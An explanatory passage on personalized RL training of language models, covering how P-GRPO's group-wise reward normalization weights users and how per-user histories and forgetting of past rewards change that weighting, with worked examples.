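Some of the groups in the experiments contain people who want different things. The MovieLens experiment clusters users by age, gender and job. On Goodreads, a reader who gives five stars to one book and two stars to another belongs to a different group for each review. The Apple researchers warn that clustering can create categories that don't reflect people's real preferences, and recommend letting users see and change their group. But if users' own ratings supplied the rewards, users could gain influence by joining a group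 whose rewards have a small standard deviation.

Giving every user a separate history avoids these problems. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that plan and use tools, and adds the result to a score for general quality. But one person supplies few rewards. If rewards follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from 8 of them is typically off by about 25%, and one estimated from 200 by about 5%. The Apple researchers likewise attribute the wide gap with fifty groups to a lack of data per group.

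### How long the past counts

Because P-GRPO normalizes over all of a group's past rewards, a group can lose influence because the model has improved at serving it. Suppose the rewards of Ana's and Ben's groups both have a standard deviation of 0.1 around their current averages. Ben's average stays the same throughout training, while Ana's rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8. The standard deviation of all her group's rewards is then 0.2, so her rewards have half the weight of Ben's. If training continues for as long again with both averages constant, her weight falls to 46% of his, because the early rewards are now even further from her group's overall mean. Her weight recovers only after much more training.

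Other methods reduce this effect. Hessel and colleagues give recent rewards more weight, at a rate the developers choose. Zhang and colleagues do the same and also average the variances measured within each batch, so a change in a user's average from one batch to the next doesn't count as spread. Xu and Ding give past rewards less weight the more the model has changed since it last answered the same prompt. They use this weighted history as a baseline and to choose which prompts to train on more often. They don't use it to rescale rewards, but developers could apply the same weighting to a standard deviation.

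The rate of forgetting would also matter if Ana and Ben had to share a response. Suppose C makes up 10% of responses in the first tenth of training and then disappears, while A and B remain equally common. C still makes up 1% of the history at the end, so Ana's normalized preference for A is 1.49 and Ben's for B is 2.01. The model would still be moving toward B because of C, which it had stopped giving long before. With faster forgetting, the two preferences would cancel.

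But a shorter history makes the weights noisier. If the history shrinks to the current sample, the method becomes GRPO, with the same majority votes in samples of two.
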